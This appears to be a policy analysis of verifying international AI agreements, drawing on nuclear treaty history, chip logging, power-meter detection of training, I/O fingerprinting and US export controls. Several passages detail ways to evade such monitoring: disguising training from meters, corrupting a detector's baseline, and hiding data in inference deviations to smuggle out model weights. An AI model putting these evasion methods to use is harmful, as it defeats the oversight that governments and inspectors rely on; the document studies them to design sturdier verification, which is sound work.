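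Detecting a violation did not save the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, failed to change Russia's behaviour and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built many missiles of the banned type. Equal rules had made inspections acceptable to both parties, but no higher authority could settle their disputes, and nothing restrained a third country that was catching up.

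### Fixed ratios at sea

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 exempted none of its parties, but it set unequal limits. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure, but American codebreakers learned from its telegrams that it would settle for 60. In return for Japan's acceptance of the lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

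The treaty halted an expensive battleship race for more than a decade without any inspectors, because battleships are hard to hide. Japan insisted on an exemption for the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans considered unfinished, and the United States and Britain each got two more ships to compensate. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed in cruisers until another treaty capped them in 1930. An AI agreement that limited the size of each training run but not the number of runs could similarly shift competition to the number of runs.

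Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as an insult and thought it would guarantee defeat in a war with the United States. Japan gave notice in December 1934, left the treaty two years later, and in 1937 began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000. The ratio was only one cause, since by then Japan had invaded Manchuria and its armed forces had gained power over its civilian politicians. Unlike most non-nuclear members of the NPT, Japan was strong enough to escape its inferior position by building more weapons.

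China's position in AI chips is closer to Japan's than to a typical NPT member's. A deal that fixed each country's share of computing power at today's level would heavily favour the United States, and China would have more reason to leave as its chip industry grew. Applying the same training cap to both countries would avoid writing a ratio into the treaty, but a limit on annual chip production would come close to setting one if it were based on each country's current output.

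### Iran: inspected, then bombed

A state under inspection can be attacked when it is suspected of cheating, as Iran was in June 2025. Iran had joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state. By that month it had, by the IAEA's estimate, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, while its power reactor at Bushehr uses fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. If enriched further, to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons need, the stock would have been enough for ten bombs. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day and that the United States soon joined in. The rule Iran was accused of breaking applied to neither attacker, since the United States is one of the five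 nuclear states the treaty recognises and Israel has never signed it.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be in operation. The strikes also ended most inspections. Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law its parliament had passed, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites. An interim deal in June was supposed to bring inspectors back, but Tehran insisted on a final agreement first, according to News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

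In September the board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any penalty in the council. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief has since said the agency must also condemn the earlier attacks. Murphy reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr in the latest quarter.

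The attacks set the programme back, but outsiders now know much less about what is left. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the enriched uranium remain at one site but cannot check this. Such material should normally be verified every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors also do not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

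Force against a member of an AI agreement could have the same effect. A government that expected an attack could move some of its chips beforehand, although chips are more fragile than uranium and useless without power. A thousand H100s in their servers weigh around 16 tonnes, so one lorry could carry them, and they could reach MIRI's main training cap in 23 days.

Other governments may also conclude that declaring a site helps an enemy target it. Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect what inspectors learn. The MIRI draft would pass all such information to the United States and China, the two members best able to use it in an attack. But Iran's experience is not typical, because few of the more than 180 other non-nuclear states in the NPT have enriched uranium to near weapons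 grade or left traces of it at undeclared sites.

Iran had not left the treaty by late November 2026, although members of its parliament had drafted bills to withdraw. In Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم*, the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian argues that Iran should stay. He calls the treaty's double standards longstanding and serious, but expects that leaving to build a bomb would expose Iran to attack before the bomb could protect it. A weaker state may thus stay in an unequal agreement because leaving looks more dangerous, which is a poor basis for cooperation with inspectors.

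### How far chips resemble uranium

Researchers on AI verification have borrowed heavily from nuclear inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods and looks for precedents in other fields. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from an IAEA framework that divides verification into smaller goals.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about the comparison. He considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms in the chips to help check compliance. States might refuse to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all have declared their nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. By his rough calculation, inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less. His optimism depends on engineers developing affordable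 ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early so that they can expand it later. He thinks states will probably accept less trouble and expense for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they consider AI less urgent.

He wants a system that can expand because of the nuclear system's worst failures. The IAEA's original inspections concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments agreed on much wider inspection powers only after Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. With AI, waiting for a similar near miss before expanding inspections might be too late.

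The supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of uranium. More than a dozen countries mine uranium and around a dozen can enrich it, while one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and another manufactures most of the best AI chips. A hidden stock of chips also loses its value within years as better chips appear, whereas highly enriched uranium stays usable for decades.

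Chips are much more widespread, however. The world has about 400 nuclear power reactors, and ordinary businesses have no use for enriched uranium. Manufacturers had sold more than 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, mostly for civilian work. That number is growing quickly, whereas the IAEA had decades to adapt its inspections to a slow-moving industry.

Inspecting often enough is a bigger difficulty. The IAEA checks highly enriched uranium monthly because a state would need roughly that long to turn it into a weapon. On the same principle, inspectors would have to check a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s about 130 times as often, because it could pass MIRI's main cap within hours. Monthly visits might be enough if only much larger runs are dangerous.

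Forbidden AI training is also harder to identify than forbidden nuclear material. Reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent cannot explode, and an inspector can measure the enrichment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. A limit on compute partly avoids this problem, since inspectors can count chips and measure the power they draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often make up for technical checks that are not ready, although an inspector standing beside a server cannot see what it is computing.

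Inspectors also cannot easily find out afterwards whether a cluster was used for a forbidden training run. When the IAEA's findings are ambiguous, it often counts a plant's nuclear material again, which is slow and expensive but can show whether any is missing. Recounting a cluster's chips would not reveal a forbidden run, because the chips would all still be there. Uranium also leaves particles behind, which led the IAEA to question Iran about undeclared sites. Chips keep no such trace of past computations, so inspectors would need records that the operator had made at the time and could not have falsified.

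## Checking what runs inside a declared cluster

Counting the chips at a declared cluster does not show whether the owner used them to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A rival needs records of what the chips ran to find that out, but the owner will want to keep most of the information in those records secret.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a way to make such records. Chips would log small traces of their work, owners would have to explain each trace, and inspectors would check the explanations. The scheme also needs a register of chips, like the one in the MIRI draft, so that inspectors know which chips they can sample.

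### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a portion of the weights and updates it after every step. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that anyone with the file can recompute, but nobody can work back from it to the file or find another file that gives the same hash. The chip would store the hash where only the firmware can write. The pauses must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand.

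If an inspector later asks for the file that produced a hash, only the original weights will match. A match proves that the chip held those weights when the hash was made, provided the firmware is genuine. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but most such attacks visibly damage the chip. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips for tampering, if necessary at a neutral site after the owner has removed the storage.

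The sample can be fairly small. Suppose a hidden run has already passed the legal limit and does a further *H* FLOP over the next *T* days. The site has *C* chips, each of which can do *a* operations a day and logs *f* snapshots a day on average. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot is

*q* = *H* ÷ (*a* × *T* × *C*) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*))

The first part of the formula is the share of the site's chips that the run needs, and the last bracketed part is the chance that one of those chips has logged a snapshot. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors must examine ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*) chips.

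At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run that spent 30 days doing another 10²⁴ FLOP after passing MIRI's main cap would occupy about 390 chips at full speed. With a snapshot every ten days on average, *q* is 0.37 per cent, so inspectors would need to examine about 630 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so the site would need about eight. Using more chips for a shorter time would not help the cheat, because the run would leave about as many snapshots, spread over more chips.

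He also calculated that about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is somewhat more capacity than manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. By his calculation, catching a run a tenth as large would take about 2,300 inspectors. In either case, they might learn of the run a month late, whereas a large site could pass MIRI's cap within hours. Snapshots would therefore seldom stop a violation, though they can deter violations by providing proof of them.

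Inspectors can't tell from a snapshot alone how a model was trained, so the owner must also keep a training transcript containing the data in the order the model received them, the settings of the run, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick pairs of consecutive copies, repeat the training between them, and check that the result is close to the later copy. An exact match is unlikely because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic build up. If the repeated segments match closely enough and the transcript leads to the snapshot, the transcript is probably accurate, and inspectors can use it to calculate how many FLOP the run used.

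Computer scientists call this kind of check proof of learning, and they have found ways to fool the original version. That version protects a developer against an outsider who claims to have trained the developer's model. A state under inspection is harder to guard against, because it has the true training transcript and might spend more compute on the forgery than on the training. Shavit leaves a forgery-proof check as an open problem.

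He does suggest two rules that would make forgery harder. Owners would have to start every run from random weights generated by a known method, so they could not present one long run as several short ones. This rule would also settle whether successive runs on the same model count together, which the MIRI draft leaves unclear. Owners would also have to log a hash of their data and settings before training began. It is not obvious how to apply this second rule to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because those attempts do not exist beforehand. Developers now train their reasoning models largely this way.

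### Six layers and the Oxford plan

Shavit's scheme depends heavily on chips that report their activity accurately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, describes six kinds of evidence, or layers, so that inspectors don't have to rely on just one. For a declared cluster, inspectors must establish that the owner described its work truthfully, that the work is allowed, and that the chips did nothing else.

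| Layer | How it would check a cluster | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected logs of their own activity | Rivals may distrust the chipmaker, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate the total work, and a trusted cluster reruns samples of what the owner declared | Engineers have yet to solve parts of the analysis |
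| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

According to the paper, any one layer could verify compliance if states fully implemented it, and using several would compensate for the faults in each. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but the paper predicts that states could evade the three technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. The layers are also not fully independent, since a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

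*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in July 2025, develops two complete designs. In both, equipment at the cluster produces hashes of all the code and data it uses. The owner later takes the originals to a neutral data centre that the two sides built and guard together. Computers there check whether the originals match the hashes and whether the work was legal, and only the results leave the building.

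The first design produces the hashes using confidential computing, a feature of some leading chips that keeps data private during a computation and certifies which program ran. The second uses narrow-purpose devices attached to the network, inside enclosures that inspectors have searched for other connections. These devices would not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory.

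Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. They expect a complete system for data centres to be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That estimate is a judgement about feasibility and isn't based on a budget, since they leave open how much the network design would cost at full scale.

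### Telling training from inference

The neutral data centre can test only the work that an owner declares. A state that wanted to hide a training run would probably claim that its chips were serving customers, so inspectors also need a way to tell training from inference.

The direction of traffic between chips can help distinguish training a model from using it (inference). Data pass forward through the model's layers in both cases, but in training, corrections also pass backward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests blocking these corrections with one-way links from the chips that hold a model's early layers to those that hold the later ones. This would probably need custom networking equipment, and it is unclear how easily an owner could cheat. Traffic inside a single server is less informative, because training and inference both split work among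 neighbouring chips. The size of a job is also a poor guide, since a state that controls the whole site can divide a large run into several that look small.

Power draw looks more promising. The chips in a large training run usually compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's electricity supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

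The researchers then tried eight disguises, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs, at a threshold that would produce about one false alarm per site every three years. The disguise also made the model learn less efficiently, and in small experiments the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get the same result.

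If that penalty held at full scale, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take between seven and fourteen months instead of four, which would give other governments much longer to notice and respond. A run that needed 10²⁴ FLOP without the disguise would still finish in 11 to 21 hours, so the meter would have less than a day to detect it. All these readings came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real data centre. They warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

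A sensor clamped to one chip's power cable can pick up much finer detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes two earlier programs that learned from examples of training and recognised it 97 or 98 per cent of the time. Some disguises that were not among those examples cut detection to as little as 43 per cent. Kimpson instead gave his program examples only of the declared work and had it flag everything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

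At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to act only when many chips raised the alarm together, which should work against a large run because it needs many chips at once. More seriously, an owner can spoil the method at the start by secretly running some training while inspectors record the permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 of permitted work, and the program then missed one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chips during the recording.

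Even a perfect sensor could not enforce a training cap by itself. A site that is allowed to train small models will show signs of training every day, and a meter cannot distinguish twenty permitted runs from one forbidden run split into twenty parts. Inspectors would have to rerun samples of the declared training runs and customer requests to confirm that they were real. They could then add up the computation that this work needed and compare it with the chips' total computation, as estimated from the meter readings.

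The accuracy of that comparison determines how much an owner can hide. With an error of 5 per cent, a site with 100,000 H100s could conceal the work of 5,000 of them. At half their rated speed, those 5,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days but would need more than six years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. A method that is accurate enough for the higher cap may therefore be useless for MIRI's cap of 10²⁴.

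### Recording everything that leaves

A hidden model is not much use until its weights or its answers leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. (I/O means input and output.) Each message would go through two stages:

1. The device replaces details in which an owner could hide a signal, such as port numbers, with random values, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information either.
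2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the rival. The owner keeps the contents.

The rival can later pick any hash and require the owner to take the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation. If the owner has misreported a fraction *m* of the records and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one 96 per cent of the time, however large the data centre was.

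Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, give each side its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. To produce the random values, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could send about 320,000 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. However, other engineers have built similar filters that handle 100,000 megabits a second on a single link. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Storing a year of the site's output would cost at most €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

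The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. When inspectors repeat a computation, the result may differ slightly, so they have to tolerate small deviations, and an owner could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. On 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, published software for this in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

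The proposal relies on other methods for several other problems. Someone could still carry a disk out of the building or send a radio signal, so guards would have to watch the site. The recorder does not limit secret incoming messages or determine whether the recorded work was legal. It also does not detect training as it happens. A state could train a forbidden model, leave it in the building and collect it on the day it expelled the inspectors, when its rivals would have no time to respond. The recorder would therefore need to be paired with power meters or taps between the chips.

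### Equal treatment and the fear of spying

A rule that binds the United States and China equally can still depend on equipment that only one of them trusts. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips, so if monitoring were built into the chips, Chinese data centres would run monitoring software approved by an American company. American inspectors would likewise distrust monitoring built into Huawei's chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate monitoring devices are fairer, because both countries can help to design and make them.

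The neutral data centre raises a similar difficulty, because its host country would be best placed to seize it if the agreement collapsed. Two centres, one in each country, would at least expose both sides to the same risk.

Owners have good reason to fear espionage, because model weights fit on a few disks and a thief who copied them would have the whole model. The main reply is that a rival would receive only hashes and test results. A hash hides the original data well unless there are few possibilities. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the rival could hash every token and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues advise putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

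Test results reveal even less. A pass or a fail is one bit, and a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. But even one bit can reveal a military secret if, for example, a rival chooses its own tests and checks whether a navy's model recognises a particular submarine. The owner could insist on seeing the tests first, but it could then prepare the model to pass them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting both sides approve a program that limits what secret tests can do. This would reduce the risk, but the two sides would still have to negotiate which tests were fair.

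Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. They want researchers to explore data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and then keep monitoring after the armed forces moved them to an undisclosed location. They also advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors would have less to spy on.

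Simulations and other work that is not AI are harder to check. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model or, for example, simulating the climate. Until someone finds one, he would leave some chips outside the scheme, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that the owner let them monitor. Armed forces that run large simulations could use this gap the way a state might use the nuclear treaty's submarine exemption, and every other member would want the same allowance. The MIRI draft has a related problem. It would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites in return for more automated checks, which engineers have not finished developing.

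### What inspectors on site could do now

Sources disagree about whether a rival could already check a declared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think resident inspectors, cameras, sensors and reruns would together be technically sufficient. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they introduced them today, but could after five years of serious effort. They differ mostly because Koopmanschap and Barten would switch off any chips that inspectors could not vouch for, and set aside the commercial and political drawbacks, while Harack and colleagues want the cluster to keep working and its owner to keep its secrets.

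With today's methods, resident inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers, watch the doors and cables, read the power meters and question the staff. They could also confirm that idle chips stayed off. To learn what the working chips were doing, they would have to read the owner's code and look at its data, as the MIRI draft provides. A government that found this unacceptable would have to switch the chips off. Four tools still have to be built or developed: the neutral data centre, the traffic recorder, a reliable test for forged transcripts and power sensors proven at a real site.

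A treaty could therefore begin with intrusive inspections and many idle chips, then allow more work as the equipment proved reliable. States can already stop a cluster by cutting its power, so better equipment would add little to that ability. It would, however, reduce what states lost by joining, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that to make governments more willing to adopt an agreement.

Laboratories could start some of this without a treaty. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of their training transcripts and let outsiders practise inspecting chips. A published hash of a model's weights would show that the model existed by the date of publication, which negotiators would need to know if they exempted models older than the agreement. Neither step would prove that a laboratory had trained nothing else.

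## US chip export controls as a test of keeping hardware from outsiders

The checks described so far work only on chips that reach a declared cluster. A treaty would also have to keep chips away from states that refused to sign. The closest test of this is the American effort, since October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The test is one-sided, because China never agreed to the controls and the United States accepted no limit on itself. But unlike any draft treaty, the controls have been in force for four years against determined buyers.

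### What counts as a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules, scores chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8-bit precision it does twice as many operations with half as many bits, so the score is the same.

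At first, the rule covered a chip only if it also had a very fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model underlying R1. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of performance per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing power, before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

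Nvidia could do this because the rule applied to each chip separately, so chips just under the limit were legal in any quantity. A treaty that limited the total speed of a cluster, as the MIRI draft does, would be harder to evade this way because slower chips would still count toward the total.

### Sorting the world into three tiers

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to nearly the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, in a top tier that could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other states under American arms embargoes formed the bottom tier and could buy almost none. Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or twice that if its government accepted American security terms.

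The rule had several exemptions. A buyer in the middle tier could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without their counting towards its country's quota. Approved cloud companies from the top tier could build beyond the quotas if they kept at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if the developer had published them.

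The middle tier included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Microsoft warned that customers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Few of these countries were likely to need their full quota of 50,000 H100s by 2027, so the ranking probably caused as much offence as the quota did. The battleship ratio of 1922 had caused similar offence in Japan.

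In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS complained that the rule would have demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026. Since nobody ever enforced the quotas, their failure shows only that countries resented them. The second-tier countries also had no say in the rule, whereas states would have to consent to a treaty, even an unequal one.

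### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch made its estimate in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege went missing or left for China. Epoch reduces this number for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived, then increases it for cases that nobody detected. It assumes, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. This gives 530,000. The second method multiplies the number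 of sellers in China by the number of chips each seems to sell, and gives 700,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had already made a similar calculation for 2024. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated that smugglers had delivered about 140,000 chips that year. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversions, with 90 per cent ranges.

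| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | starts from the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch's count of sellers follows the CNAS method. In Epoch's other approach, which lists individual cases, two cases make up about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, and no court has ruled on either. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of it as reaching China. In the other, Megaspeed,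 a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A plea deal in a third case, against a company called Hao Global, covers far fewer chips, 1,776.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but errors in the records might too.

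Whether this much leakage means the controls have failed depends on their purpose. If the aim is to keep American companies ahead, the controls have worked fairly well. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, written before the 2026 estimate, Epoch judged that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to close much of the gap.

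A treaty with a low training cap could not work if anything like 3 per cent of the world's chips were smuggled. A thousand H100s, about 0.005 per cent of the world's stock, would be enough to break MIRI's main cap within a month, and 660,000 would fill more than 41,000 clusters of sixteen. A cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be safer, because a cheat would need something like 100,000 smuggled chips in one place to reach it within months, and many sellers in China seem to deal in dozens or hundreds at a time.

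### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country. An October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate such sales.

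BIS changed its position on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited this. Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

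Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month at half their rated speed. The threshold should therefore prevent a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, but it would not stop a run that broke MIRI's cap.

The rule also brings back something like a middle tier. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to use those countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there if they submit monthly reports, so an American company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates needs licences too, except for deals between companies that the United States has already approved.

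China has promised countermeasures. Malaysia's trade minister, by contrast, said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would be a small national version of the register a treaty would need, in a country with no frontier developer of its own. Malaysia was already suspected of being a smuggling route, and the announcement came days before the new rule, so it is better evidence of what American pressure can achieve than of what countries would do voluntarily.

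### Tracking chips from factory to server

Most of the alleged smuggling happened after a sale that looked legal. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* therefore proposes that the United States certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. These companies would report to BIS and carry tagged cargo with digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper ones.

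A treaty could go further and track every new chip from the factory to a declared cluster, as the MIRI draft would. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because few factories can make the chips and nobody could yet build another in secret. They leave out the considerable legal and commercial obstacles, since the United States would have to let inspectors stop production of its own companies' chips as well as China's.

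The United States has begun to regulate chip manufacturers. In 2024, TSMC found that a customer had apparently been ordering circuits that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise or the designer is on an approved list. Tracking must therefore start with the customer's identity, because a serial number is no use if the factory delivers the chip to a smuggler.

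After installation, the question is whether a chip is still where its owner claims. The most demanding method is a ping. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply to a server there in less than 25 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. Ordinary network delays make the estimate less precise, so a chip just across a border might pass. The method fails if someone extracts the key and replies from a computer in the permitted country. A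 smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The authorities would notice the missing replies, but the chip would keep working unless it needed regular permission to run. The method also can't detect a Chinese customer remotely renting a chip that has stayed in the permitted country.

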